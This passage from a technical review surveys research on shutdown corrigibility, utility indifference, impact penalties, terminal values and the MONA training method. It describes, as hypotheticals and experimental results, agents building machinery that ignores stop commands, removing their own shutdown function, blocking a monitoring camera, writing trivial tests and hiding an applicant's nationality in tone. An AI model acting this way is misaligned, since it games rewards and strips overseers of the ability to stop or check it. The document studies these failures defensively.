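| Shutdown value, after a press | 0 | −1000 |
| Correction | 100 − 0 = 100 | 101 − (−1000) = 1101 |
| Total after a press | 0 + 100 = 100 | −1000 + 1101 = 101 |

The agent gets 101 from the machinery that ignores the command and 100 from the machinery that obeys, whether or not anyone presses the button, so it builds the machinery that nobody can stop. Even if the consequences are bad enough to give a shutdown value of −1,000,000, the correction rises to 1,000,101 and the total is still 101.

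The paper's Theorem 6 is the general result. If one action is better by ε under U_N and another is better by δ under U_S, the agent prefers the first, however small ε and however large δ. This follows from the calculation above, because the agent values each action at N, so its choice depends on ε, the difference in N, and not on δ, the difference in S.

The correction stops the agent from caring whether someone presses the button, but it also stops the agent from caring what happens if they do. Without the correction, the agent would have behaved better on the construction site. It would have valued the obedient machinery at 100(1 − p) and the other kind at 101(1 − p) − 1000p, so it would have chosen the obedient kind unless p, the chance of a press, was below one in 1,001. But it would also have had a reason to keep people away from the button.

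The saving that motivates the agent can come from almost any source. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers a simpler form of compensation, which gives the agent the reward it would have gained after reaching a point where people can switch it off. The agent then allows the shutdown if it would lose a little by avoiding that point, but avoids the shutdown if it can gain a little by doing so, for instance by reusing the button's parts. In his example, a one-in-twenty chance of losing 50 then leaves the owner with an expected loss overall. The *Pedagogical Guide* describes an agent that coordinates drones around the world and won't sacrifice any of its normal performance to make sure they can land safely if someone presses the button.

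An agent's own code is vulnerable in the same way. *Utility indifference*, an article on the online reference site Arbital, applies Armstrong's first proposal to an agent that can modify itself. If the agent removed its shutdown function, the result would be disastrous when someone pressed the button, but the agent would expect a correspondingly larger bonus in that case, so it would have no reason to keep the function. The article traces the fault to the minus sign in front of the shutdown goal. Soares and colleagues say that another version by Armstrong avoids this failure but makes the agent take bad gambles because it acts as if it had false beliefs.

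Carey and Everitt find the same weakness when they work out the conditions under which compensation makes an agent obey. One condition is that the agent and any subagents must still be able to shut down after whatever first action the agent's normal goal recommends. On the construction site, that condition fails as soon as the agent has written the software.

In other settings, designers want this cancellation. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a robot that gives wristbands to adults at the door of a concert and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. If it gets rewards for both jobs, it gives everyone a wristband so that it can serve more drinks. When a correction cancels its later gains, the robot goes back to giving wristbands only to people who look old enough. The correction works because it stops the robot from preparing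 for its next goal. On the construction site, the next goal is to shut down safely, and people want the agent to prepare for it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also mention cancelling slightly less than the full value of the later goal, because an agent that expects to gain nothing from the correction has no motive to keep it. This change would also affect which machinery the agent chooses. If 1% of the shutdown value remained, machinery that ignores the command would be worth 101 − 10 = 91 after a press, and the agent would choose machinery that obeys whenever it put the chance of a press above one in ten.

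The agent would then again have a small stake in whether the button is pressed. If it had already built the unstoppable machinery, it would accept a loss of up to 10 to prevent an otherwise certain press. A larger remainder would make it prepare more carefully for shutdown, but would also give it more reason to interfere with the button.

### How much a working stop command is worth

Theorem 6 reflects a conflict between two of the requirements. Under the fifth, the agent must maximise U_N unless someone presses the button. An agent that follows this strictly must choose the machinery worth 101 over the obedient machinery worth 100, whatever happens after a press. Under the fourth, it must choose the obedient machinery. Soares and colleagues conclude that an agent can't behave exactly like a U_N maximiser before a press and also preserve its shutdown behaviour. They leave open how much time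 and effort the agent should spend preserving that behaviour.

One possible answer is that the agent should make sure its creations obey shutdown commands "at all costs". The paper rejects this in a footnote, because the agent might spend valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down if asked. Like Goldstein and Robinson's paperclip maker, the agent could never be completely certain, so the checking would have no natural end and the agent might never build anything. If shutdown always came first, the agent would give up 99 of its 100 units of normal value to cut the chance of a failed stop from one in a million to one in two million.

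The agent therefore needs some rate at which to trade normal work for the ability to stop. If the chance of a press were one in a hundred and a failed stop did 1000 units of harm, an owner would want the agent to give up to about 10 units of normal value for obedient machinery, but not 50. Two things make this calculation difficult. The agent may be able to change the chance of a press, which is why the designers introduced the correction. The harm from a failed stop also has to be in the same units as U_N, the function that the programmers already suspect of containing mistakes.

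People also disagree about whether making agents safe to shut down is worth the loss in performance. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax" on performance, and that the case for expecting AI systems to resist shutdown in a catastrophe needs more evidence. He considers whether an agent shuts down on request and whether it tries to prevent requests, but sets aside whether it preserves people's ability to shut it down later, so his doubts have less force against the fourth requirement. The agent on the construction site doesn't resist anyone, and its owner would want a working stop command even if the worst possible outcome were a damaged crane.

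A more direct remedy is to penalise the agent for building anything that ignores the stop command. If a penalty of 2 is subtracted from U_N, the unstoppable machinery is worth 99 instead of 101, and the agent builds machinery that can be stopped. Soares and colleagues find such penalties generally unsatisfactory. The agent could still gain the extra unit by finding unstoppable machinery that the definition of the penalty didn't cover, so it would have a reason to look for some. They compare this to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread, so that it competes with the heating coil.

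Their objection is strongest when the agent is more ingenious than the people who define the charge. On a building site with a dozen known kinds of machine, engineers could list and test them all, and a charge might work well enough. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) offers a design that Holtman says meets all five requirements. Hudson and Nayebi have each extended their designs to cover the agents that an agent creates.

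### Missing from the score or cancelled out

An episode-bounded agent would also build the machinery that ignores the command if people were going to press the button only after its episode had ended, because its score leaves out everything that happens after that point. The compensated agent makes the same choice because the correction adds back the 1000 that its score loses.

This matters once someone has pressed the button. Suppose the monitoring program has a working off switch and U_S counts a program left running as a failure. The compensated agent will use the switch, because after a press it is trying to satisfy U_S and has no normal work left to protect. The episode-bounded agent leaves the program running. The compensated agent fails when a clean shutdown needed preparation beforehand, as in the construction site example. After the press, it would try to stop the machinery, but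 the software it wrote earlier gives it no way to do so.

The two agents also differ in how far ahead they look when nobody presses the button. U_N can cover any length of time, so if it includes the machine's breakdown at step 15, the compensated agent will service the machine at step 10. It will also take the customer's order at step 9 and plan to deliver it at step 12.

But it makes these plans as if nobody will ever shut it down. Even if a press at step 11 is almost certain, it has no reason to set aside the 2 that the delivery will cost or to tell anyone else about the order. It can therefore leave as many open commitments as the bounded agent does, although it would have honoured them if it had kept running.

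The compensated agent is easier to interrupt while both agents are working. If shut down, the bounded agent loses the rest of its reward, whereas the compensated agent receives a correction equal to the reward it loses.

The two agents also need different remedies. A longer episode or an earlier inspection can fix the bounded agent's behaviour. Neither a longer horizon nor a larger penalty in U_S would change what the compensated agent builds, because the correction grows to match any loss after a press. The designer would have to leave part of that loss uncancelled or add a penalty for unstoppable machinery to U_N.

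## Penalising the state an agent leaves at the end

A penalty for building unstoppable machinery covers one kind of harm, which the designer has to think of beforehand. An impact penalty also covers harms the designer hasn't named in advance.

Most proposals share a form that Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write roughly as follows:

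score = task reward − λ × d(actual state, baseline state)

The deviation, d, measures how far the actual state is from the baseline, and the weight λ (lambda) sets the agent's penalty per unit of deviation.

### A charge at the last step

Most published versions apply the penalty at every step. For an episode-bounded agent, the charge at the last step, T, is the important one, because that is the state in which the aftermath begins:

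G = R(1) + … + R(T) − λ × d(state at T, baseline at T)

The score still stops at T, but much of the later harm depends on something already true at T, such as a worn bearing or a program still running. If d includes the bearing, an agent with no interest in step 15 has a reason to leave the bearing in good condition at step 10. Applying the penalty only at the end also lets the agent disrupt things temporarily, for example by taking the machine apart to service it, as long as it puts everything back in time.

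In the ten-step example, suppose the baseline is a machine in good order and d is the wear at the end of the episode, which is 0.5 without a service and 0 with one. The agent scores 10 − 0.5λ without a service and 9 with one, so it services the machine when λ exceeds 2.

The penalty doesn't depend on the size of the eventual loss. Whether the breakdown costs the owner 20 or 20,000, the wear at step 10 is 0.5, and with λ = 3 the agent would give up at most 1.5 to avoid it. The designer therefore has to choose a λ large enough for a loss that nobody may have estimated. If d doesn't include wear, both plans have a deviation of 0, so the agent skips the service however large λ is. A measure that covers only the physical condition of the workshop would also miss the monitoring program and the customer's order.

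### The case for a general penalty

The main argument for impact penalties is that nobody can list everything an agent shouldn't do. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) give as examples an agent that breaks vases while carrying a box across a room and one that deletes files unnecessarily while removing a computer virus. Designers usually watch the agent and correct its reward each time something like this goes wrong. That works badly for latent risks, since the harm appears only after the agent has finished.

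Designers write a reward function, see what the agent does, and write a better one. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) argue in *Conservative Agency* that this works only if the agent hasn't already done something irreversible. A factory robot that breaks expensive equipment has damaged its ability to do almost any job the designers might want next. A robot that stays able to pursue many different goals will probably stay able to pursue the right one, even if nobody has yet told it what that is.

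An impact penalty also keeps the agent's horizon the same, whereas a longer episode would give the agent a reason to plan further ahead. If the episode ends at step 10 and the penalty is applied then, nothing that happens at step 11 can change the score, so the safety argument for bounded agents still applies.

The designer still has to decide which changes matter. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for each kilogram of waste. The system would choose the reaction that produces the least waste for a given output, even if that waste is toxic and another reaction would produce a larger amount of harmless waste. Changing the penalty weight λ doesn't solve this, because a high λ shuts the plant down and a low λ may let it release poison.

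### Losing the ability to reach states or goals

One simple measure of deviation is how hard it would be to return to the baseline state. But any irreversible action makes a return impossible, so the agent receives the maximum penalty whether it breaks one vase or a hundred. An agent that has to break eggs to make an omelette would therefore receive no further penalty for wrecking the kitchen.

Krakovna and colleagues therefore propose relative reachability, which counts how many other states the agent has put out of reach. The reachability of state y from state x is

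R(x; y) = the highest achievable average of γᴺ

where N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if it can never get there. The deviation of the actual state s from the baseline s′ is the average loss of reachability over all states:

d(s; s′) = (1 / number of states) × Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

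A room with three vases, each either whole or broken, has eight possible arrangements, all reachable while every vase is whole. If γ = 1, d is 0.5 after one vase breaks, because only four arrangements remain reachable. It is 0.75 after two break and 0.875 after all three. Each additional broken vase increases d, but by half as much as the one before.

Attainable utility preservation, the method in *Conservative Agency*, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, which the agent is not supposed to pursue. For each goal i, the agent learns Qᵢ(s, a), the best return it could get on that goal after taking action a in state s. It then compares each action with doing nothing, written ∅:

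penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The agent divides this by the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), so that the units of the goals don't matter, and multiplies the result by λ. The goals can be random, and five were enough in the experiments, which suggests an action that damages one goal tends to damage many others.

The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that disables its off switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, so a penalty for losses alone would not discourage it from doing so. Experiments in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* support this choice. When the baseline was the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing throughout, some agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while those penalised for changes in either direction did not.

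The original form of this method is weak at preventing harm that occurs after the episode ends. No auxiliary goal can yield reward after that point, so ending the episode reduces every Qᵢ to zero. The agent therefore gets 1 − λ for finishing a task worth 1, whatever condition it leaves the room in. Only the penalties at earlier steps discourage it from making a mess.

### What the agent could still do afterwards

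The future-task method connects the agent's reward directly to what is possible after the present task. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, argue that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else in the same place later. Nothing resets the environment between tasks, so the next task begins in whatever state the agent has left. The agent doesn't know what that task will be, but it earns an auxiliary reward for being able to do it:

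r_aux(s) = β × D(s) × Σ F(i) Vᵢ(s)

F(i) is the probability that the next task is task i. Each task is to reach a particular goal state, and in the basic version every state is equally likely to be the next goal. Vᵢ(s) is the average of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps an optimal policy takes to reach task i's goal from s. The weight β plays the same role as λ. If the agent breaks a vase, Vᵢ falls to 0 for every task that needs a whole vase, and the agent loses the reward those tasks would have contributed.

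The factor D(s) is 1 in a terminal state, where the task ends, and 1 − γ in any other state. Krakovna and colleagues, like Murphy, treat 1 − γ as the chance that the present task ends at any given step and the next one begins. With γ = 0.99, a non-terminal state counts for a hundredth as much as a terminal one. In a twenty-step episode, about 82% of the total weight falls on the final state.

These weights also give the agent no reason to put off finishing. If it stayed in one state forever, it would collect (1 − γ)(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 1 times the value of that state, the same as if it ended there immediately.

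The basic version rewards the agent for what it could do later, which gives it an unwanted incentive to preserve options even when something else would remove them. In one test, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a customer who will eat it. The agent takes the dish off the belt because eating the sushi would make any future task involving the dish impossible. A more capable agent might hoard resources or avoid shutdown for the same reason.

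Krakovna and colleagues remove this motive with a baseline policy, such as doing nothing. They calculate the state s′ that this policy would have reached if it had run from the start of the episode. The agent then gets credit for a future task only to the extent that the task would also have been possible from s′. If chance plays no part in the environment, the value becomes

Vᵢ(s, s′) = min(Vᵢ(s), Vᵢ(s′))

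If the agent does nothing, the customer eats the sushi, so Vᵢ(s′) is 0 for every task that needs it. The agent therefore earns no auxiliary reward by taking the dish. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in deterministic environments, no policy earns more auxiliary reward than the baseline policy, so the agent can't raise this reward by accumulating options it wouldn't otherwise have had.

Chance makes the comparison harder. Suppose a person has a one in ten probability of walking into the room and breaking a vase. The agent shouldn't interfere when that happens, but otherwise it should avoid breaking the vase itself. It would need to know which case it is in, and Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to arrange that outside a simulation.

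The method also assumes that whoever does the next task will do it perfectly. Suppose the next job in the workshop takes ten steps on the machine. A perfect successor would service the machine first and finish in eleven steps, so skipping the service lowers Vᵢ from 0.99¹⁰ to 0.99¹¹, a difference of about 0.009. Even if every future task needed the machine, the agent would give up a step of earnings to service it only if β were above about 110. But the real owner doesn't know that the machine needs servicing, and loses 20.

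### Tests on small boards

Early experiments used gridworlds, simple simulated boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* compares baselines and measures in several of them. In the Box world, the shortest route to the goal pushes a box into a corner, where it stays stuck, while a slightly longer route pushes it to one side. Penalising only the difficulty of returning to the baseline failed with every baseline, because moving the box in either direction rules out an exact return. Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation led the agent to take the longer route.

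The choice of baseline mattered more on the sushi belt. When the baseline was the starting state, both these measures led the agent to take the dish, because the customer eating it counted as a deviation. Baselines that accounted for what would happen without the agent avoided this.

The researchers tuned the penalty's weight separately for each world, using a performance score that the agent couldn't observe. The results therefore show that a suitable weight exists for each of these worlds, but a designer who doesn't know all the possible harms has no such score to tune the weight with.

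Krakovna and colleagues tested the future-task method on the same kind of board. They added two puzzles in which the agent may leave boxes stuck while collecting coins. The table gives the average number of times per episode that the agent interfered with the sushi or, in the other worlds, caused a side effect.

| Auxiliary reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
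| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not run |
| Future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not run |
| Future tasks, with baseline, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

A reward for being able to return to the start fails in the coin puzzles because collecting a coin is irreversible. The agent loses that reward as soon as it collects a coin, so it then has no reason to be careful with the boxes. The exact future-task method with a baseline avoided every problem, but it ran out of memory on the puzzle with three boxes. The neural network could handle that puzzle, but its agent still left about one box stuck per episode.

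Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, tested more directly whether a careful agent is better placed to pursue a different goal. They let an agent work for ten steps and then gave it a new goal, which they drew at random 1,000 times. In the box world, an agent trained with attainable utility preservation scored higher than an unpenalised one on 78% of the new goals. In a world where the agent had to avoid bumping into a person, it scored higher on only 49%, and the researchers weren't sure why. It did far better in both worlds when the new goal explicitly included avoiding the side effect. Preserving the ability to pursue random goals can protect something people care about, but it doesn't reliably help with the next goal.

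### SafeLife and the thousand steps after the exit

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) presents a larger test that directly measures part of the aftermath. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent earns points for building or removing certain patterns, then leaves through an exit. Nearby green patterns don't affect its reward, but they are fragile, and a small disturbance can keep spreading after the agent has gone.

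To score side effects, the researchers let the board run on after the episode ends and sample 1,000 states. They do the same with a copy of the board on which the agent never acted. For each kind of cell, they calculate how often it occupies each square in the two sets of states. The score is roughly how much living pattern they would have to move, and how far, to make the two sets match, so zero is a perfect score.

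This method can distinguish temporary from lasting damage. Some levels contain both fragile oscillating patterns and chaotic ones that soon grow back. The damage from walking through either looks similar at first, but only the oscillating pattern is still damaged long afterwards. Wainwright and Eckersley want researchers to use the score only for testing, because an agent trained on it might simply learn to protect green cells.

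Agents without a penalty caused large side effects, and after some early improvement they became more efficient without becoming safer. A simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state made some side effects worse in levels containing devices that keep producing new cells. The agent destroyed those new cells to bring the board closer to how it began.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, had more success with attainable utility preservation. They used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network produced by compressing views of the board into one number. On one building task, the agent caused 28% of the side effects of an unpenalised agent. On a harder version with more green cells, the figure was 63%, and the agent also earned less reward. On a task with unpredictable new cells, it caused 39% of the side effects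 and earned 11% more reward. As they describe it, the side-effect score compares the boards only at the end of the episode, so these figures may not show how much damage would have appeared later.

### What other people could still do

An agent may leave itself plenty of options while making it harder for others to achieve their goals. In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) therefore give the agent an extra reward when it reaches a terminal state, equal to others' expected future return multiplied by a "caring coefficient". The calculation can allow for people who have different abilities from the agent and who don't act perfectly.

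This changes the result in the workshop. If the agent knows the owner won't inspect the machine, it can count the full loss of 20. It will then spend 1 on the service if its caring coefficient is above 0.05.

In the main experiment, two agents enter a simulated workshop one after the other, and each has to make a box. The factory needs a key, and there is only one. With a coefficient of zero, the first agent leaves with the key, so the second can't do its job. With a small positive coefficient, it puts the key back before leaving. With a large one, it also carries extra materials to the factory for the second agent, even when this takes at least as much effort as it saves the second agent.

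In another version, both agents work at the same time, and the first improvement requires only a small sacrifice. Returning the key lowers the first agent's reward from −24 to −25 and raises the second agent's from −123 to −33. The first agent does this once its coefficient exceeds 1/90. If the coefficient is above 1, it lets the other agent use the key first, which swaps their rewards without changing the total.

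Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues point out that an agent expecting a bad final score might avoid reaching a terminal state. A fixed time limit prevents this. They leave open the harder problem of where the estimates of other people's future returns would come from. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024) applies the idea to a robot chef in a shared student kitchen, which should clean up after cooking and not finish the milk if others might need it.

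### Choosing λ

The agent ignores the penalty if its weight, λ, is too small, and does nothing if λ is too large. Under attainable utility preservation, the agent gets 1 − λ for finishing the task, so it never finishes once λ exceeds 1. In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues found that their agent became more cautious as they raised λ and eventually stopped moving. Wainwright and Eckersley thought λ = 1 was a good compromise for their simple penalty, although side effects were still common at that value.

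The useful range of λ can be narrow. Suppose the measure in the ten-step example counts products as well as damage, so each step of production adds 4 to the deviation. Leaving the machine idle scores 0, servicing it and working for nine steps scores 9 − 36λ, and working for ten steps without a service scores 10 − 40.5λ. The agent services the machine and then works, as the owner wants, only if λ is between about 0.22 and 0.25.

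A cautious designer might start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that this can take the agent straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour. In the example, a designer who lowers λ in steps of 0.1 would see the agent do nothing at 0.3, then work but skip the service at 0.2.

Krakovna and colleagues instead choose the largest β that still lets the agent complete its task. They required full reward from agents that used exact calculations and at least 90% from those that used a neural network. This keeps the loss of performance small, but it also limits how much reward the agent can give up to avoid harm. In the workshop, servicing the machine lowers the agent's earnings from 10 to 9. Requiring full earnings would rule out any β large enough to make the agent service the machine, while requiring 90% would just allow such a β.

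Turner and colleagues give the weight a more definite meaning. They show that if there is a probability p at each step that the designer will tell the agent its true goal, the agent should balance its present reward against any loss of ability to pursue other goals, with a weight of p/(1 − p) on the loss. This weight is about 0.11 if p is 0.1, and 1 if p is 0.5. The designer still needs to know which goals are plausible, but can base the weight on how soon a correction is likely.

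### Penalties for language-model agents

*Small agents should know what their tools do*, a paper from October 2026, notes that research on the side effects of language-model agents has mostly focused on evaluation. In one such test, a language model imitates the agent's tools so that researchers can see risky actions without suffering the consequences. The paper contrasts this research with work in reinforcement learning, where a penalty changes the agent's incentives.

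*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation to language-model agents. Several overseers, which may be weaker models, score both the action the agent proposes at each step and a safe default, such as doing nothing. The penalty is the sum of the differences between the two sets of scores, so the method doesn't require calculating how well the agent could pursue a set of auxiliary goals.

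They also adjust λ as the agent works:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

Here α is the rate of harm the designer will accept, the loss measures the harm the last action did on a scale from 0 to 1, and η controls the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.05, an action with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.95η and a harmless one lowers it by 0.05η, so nineteen harmless actions cancel the effect of one harmful action. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss eventually falls to α or below if the default action is safe enough.

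In tests of the method on a modified set of software-repair tasks, weaker overseers restrained a stronger agent that was trying to cause harm. In text-based games, the method greatly reduced ethical violations without lowering reward. The violation rate was close to the target in both settings.

This design handles the choice of λ better than a fixed weight does, but it penalises individual actions rather than the state the agent leaves at the end. It also depends on someone observing the harm soon after the action. If an agent leaves a program running and the bill arrives a month later, λ stays too low throughout the episode unless an overseer recognises the risk when the agent starts the program.

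## Making the agent or its overseer value the aftermath

An impact penalty reduces the agent's reward for changing the workshop, regardless of what those changes later cost the owner. The owner could instead add to the agent's reward the value of having a serviced machine at the end of step 10. Servicing takes one step, in which the agent would otherwise earn 1, so any value above 1 would be enough to make it service the machine. Planners call this a terminal value, and they use it when a system will keep running after their plan ends.

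### The water left in a reservoir

Suppose a power company plans one week at a time. It has 10 units of water behind its dam, and no rain will fall for two weeks. Each week, the first four units it uses earn 5 each, because it can sell that power when demand is high, and any further units earn 2 each. If the company counts only the first week's income, it uses all the water that week and earns 20 + 12 = 32, but has nothing to sell in the second week. If it keeps six units for the second week, it earns 20 in the first week and 24 in the second, or 44 in total.

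A one-week plan can get the same result if it also credits the company with a set price for each unit left at the end. At a price of 3, the company uses the four units that earn 5 and keeps the six that would earn only 2. Any price between 2 and 5 works. At a price of 1, the company drains the reservoir as before. At a price of 6, it uses no water in the first week, and its total over the two weeks is again only 32.

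Khadem, Rougé and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating the Economic Value of Interannual Reservoir Storage in Water Resource Systems*, write the general problem roughly as

total benefit = f(1) + f(2) + … + f(T) + ν(state after T)

where f(t) is the benefit in period t and ν is the terminal value. They include ν so that the plan doesn't empty the reservoirs at the end.

Models that plan energy systems over several decades have the same weakness. *Optimising for the long game* (Ruiz Manuel, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls it "end effects". Near the end of the plan, these models favour gas turbines, which are cheap to build and expensive to run, over wind and hydropower. A common remedy is to credit each plant for its unused life. Without discounting, a plant that costs 100, lasts forty years and is built ten years before the plan ends gets a credit of 75. The few studies that have tested such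 credits found that they reduce end effects but don't remove them.

A planner can also set a fixed target for the water left in storage at the end. *Optimal Generation and Transmission Expansion Planning Addressing Short-Term Constraints* (2019) requires every reservoir to finish at its starting level. In the example, this rule would stop the company from using any water in the first week. *DRL-Based Medium-Term Planning of Renewable-Integrated Self-Scheduling Cascaded Hydropower* (2025) describes both methods, with storage targets as hard limits and water prices as softer guidance. If a power shortage made every unit worth 20 this week, a company that priced stored water at 3 per unit would use the whole reservoir, while one with a storage target of six units would still keep six.

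Somebody has to choose the price or the target in advance, and may choose badly. The model in *Management strategies for hydropower plants a simple dynamic programming approach* (2023) prices missing water at what it could earn if the plant had no running costs. That is more than the plant can make from it, so the best plan always ends with the dam full. In *A Carryover Storage Valuation Framework for Medium-Term Cascaded Hydropower Planning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) blame low storage at California's Shasta Dam in 2021 on operators who valued future water too little, and spillway damage at Arizona's Glen Canyon Dam on operators who valued it too much. The Glen Canyon case is less clear, because a bad forecast may have mattered more than a bad price. In June 1983, shortly before the reservoir rose past its normal maximum, official forecasts of the inflow went from 11.3 million to 14.6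 million acre-feet in eight days.

Planners can sometimes learn from experience how much to value what remains at the end of an episode. Khadem and colleagues split 72 years of Californian water records into one-year plans and searched for the terminal values that gave the best results over the whole period. In their model of 30 reservoirs, this cut the average yearly shortage by 80% and its cost by 98%, compared with a more cautious approximation of historical practice. Each plan still relied on knowing that year's inflows in advance. The method also needs a long record of similar years, which an owner won't have for a new kind of program or promise.

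Planning further ahead can remove the need to put a price on what is left at the end. A battery operator might plan two days, carry out only the first and then plan again. *How long is long enough?* (Prat, Lusby and colleagues, 2024) gives a test for whether the plan looks far enough ahead. The operator solves the problem twice, once with the battery ending as empty as possible and once as full as possible. If both solutions leave the same charge at the end of the first day, nothing that happens after the second day can change what the operator should do on the first. For some problems, no plan is long enough. The method also relies on replanning before the plan runs out, whereas an agent facing shutdown carries out the plan's last steps as well.

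### Time-outs and true endings

A terminal value makes sense only if something follows. Pardo and colleagues therefore distinguish a task that has really ended, for example because a robot has fallen over, from one that a time limit has interrupted. Many learning methods keep an estimate, v, of the reward still to come from each state. After a step that brings reward r, they move the estimate for the previous state towards a target:

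- if the task has really ended, the target is r
- otherwise, including at a time-out, the target is r + γ × v(next state)

Treating a time-out as a true ending teaches the agent that nothing follows, which is why it jumps at the last step in the earlier toy problem. The correct target includes the discounted value of the state it jumps to. Every step there gives a reward of −1, so with γ = 0.99 that state is worth −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100. A jump at the last step is then worth 1 − 0.99 × 100 = −98, so the agent stays where it is. The same correction stopped the one-legged robot from throwing itself forward at the end of an episode. After training in episodes of only 200 steps, it could hop for at least a million steps.

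This works only if the estimates are reliable. Pardo and colleagues recommend starting training episodes from varied states, because an agent that always starts in the same place may never encounter later states. In the workshop, an agent that always starts with a fresh machine and stops at step 10 never encounters a breakdown. If some episodes started with a machine that had already run for ten steps without a service, that machine would fail at step 5, and the agent could learn that leaving a machine in that condition is harmful.

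The estimate also covers only the agent's own future rewards. If the owner switches the agent off for good at step 10, the agent's work has really ended, but the workshop carries on. The agent will receive no more reward there, so a designer who wants it to care about the workshop has to estimate what the workshop's condition is worth to the owner.

### Harmlessness beyond the interaction

Developers already want AI systems to avoid causing harm that occurs long after a conversation ends. In Carlsmith's example, a user asks for help building a bomb. The lab may train the model only on short conversations, but it wants the model to refuse even if the bomb won't go off for a decade. People also don't want a model to do a short task in a way that poisons the drinking water a century later. Carlsmith sees this concern about later harm as one of several pressures towards AI systems with long-term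 goals.

However, even a strictly episode-bounded model has a reason to refuse if the person who rates its answer thinks about the bomb and immediately gives a low score. Carlsmith suggests that people could prevent many long-term harms this way, by working out for themselves where a model's proposals would lead.

He also thinks such a model could help with long-term projects. Suppose someone wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year, and asks an AI for the next step. The AI optimises only for the reward it gets for that answer. If the person can recognise a good next step without being able to think of one, the AI earns the most reward by suggesting steps that actually lead to the money.

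### MONA and the overseer's approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turn this division of labour into a training method. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and the team at Google DeepMind includes David Lindner, who also worked on impact penalties. Instead of adding up rewards over an episode, MONA trains an agent to choose the action with the highest value of

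immediate reward + approval

for that step alone. The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects.

In the workshop, a production step earns an immediate reward of 1 and a service earns none. An overseer who expects a breakdown can give the service an approval of 5, and the agent will then do the service even though it gives no weight to step 15. The agent looks ahead even less than an episode-bounded one, since it ignores the rewards of its next step, but the approval it acts on takes the aftermath into account.

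MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward through a series of actions that its designers wouldn't want. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has an incentive to influence the reward and approval for its current step, but not any later state or reward. The agent therefore gains nothing from a trick that would only raise its reward at a later step. They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both.

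In the first setting, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An evaluator rewarded it for correct tests but didn't check whether they covered the whole problem. Ordinary training produced very simple tests that bad code could pass. The model trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward, but its code did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

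The second setting used invented loan applications in which the applicant's nationality always predicted the right answer and their cash flow did so 70% of the time. The model had to rewrite each application without the nationality and then decide using only the rewritten version. With ordinary training, it learned to encode the nationality in its tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and those of an otherwise identical English applicant with more doubt. MONA scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality didn't affect its results.

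In the third, a small gridworld, the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. An ordinary agent used one box to block the camera and then collected the reward for both. A MONA agent pushed in one box and stopped. *MONA three month later*, a follow-up from the same team, reports that MONA training could also remove the camera-blocking behaviour from an agent that had already learned it.

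The researchers also varied how far ahead the gridworld agent looked. A longer horizon made it more likely to block the camera, but when they added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, an intermediate horizon let the agent perform well without blocking the camera. At these intermediate horizons, the agent adds up its rewards for a few steps and then adds the overseer's approval, so the approval works much like the price on water left in the reservoir.

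These results are good evidence that one-step training removes the incentive for tricks that need several steps. But all three settings test for cheating within an episode, and none measures damage after it ends. How well MONA would protect the workshop depends on what the overseer can foresee.

### What approval does not prevent

MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one action. In the programming task, the model could have written code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Flattering a user is another single-step trick. Farquhar and colleagues think such tricks are usually easier to detect than multi-step ones, and they advise designers to make each step small enough for the overseer to judge. Each step must also be too small to do unacceptable damage by itself, which may be hard to arrange for a very capable agent.

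The agent still has an incentive to make the overseer believe an action will turn out well. It could also pursue a trick that training doesn't reward, for instance because its developers gave it a character that favours such behaviour. According to the follow-up, MONA doesn't directly address the danger of a model learning the wrong goal and behaving differently once in use.

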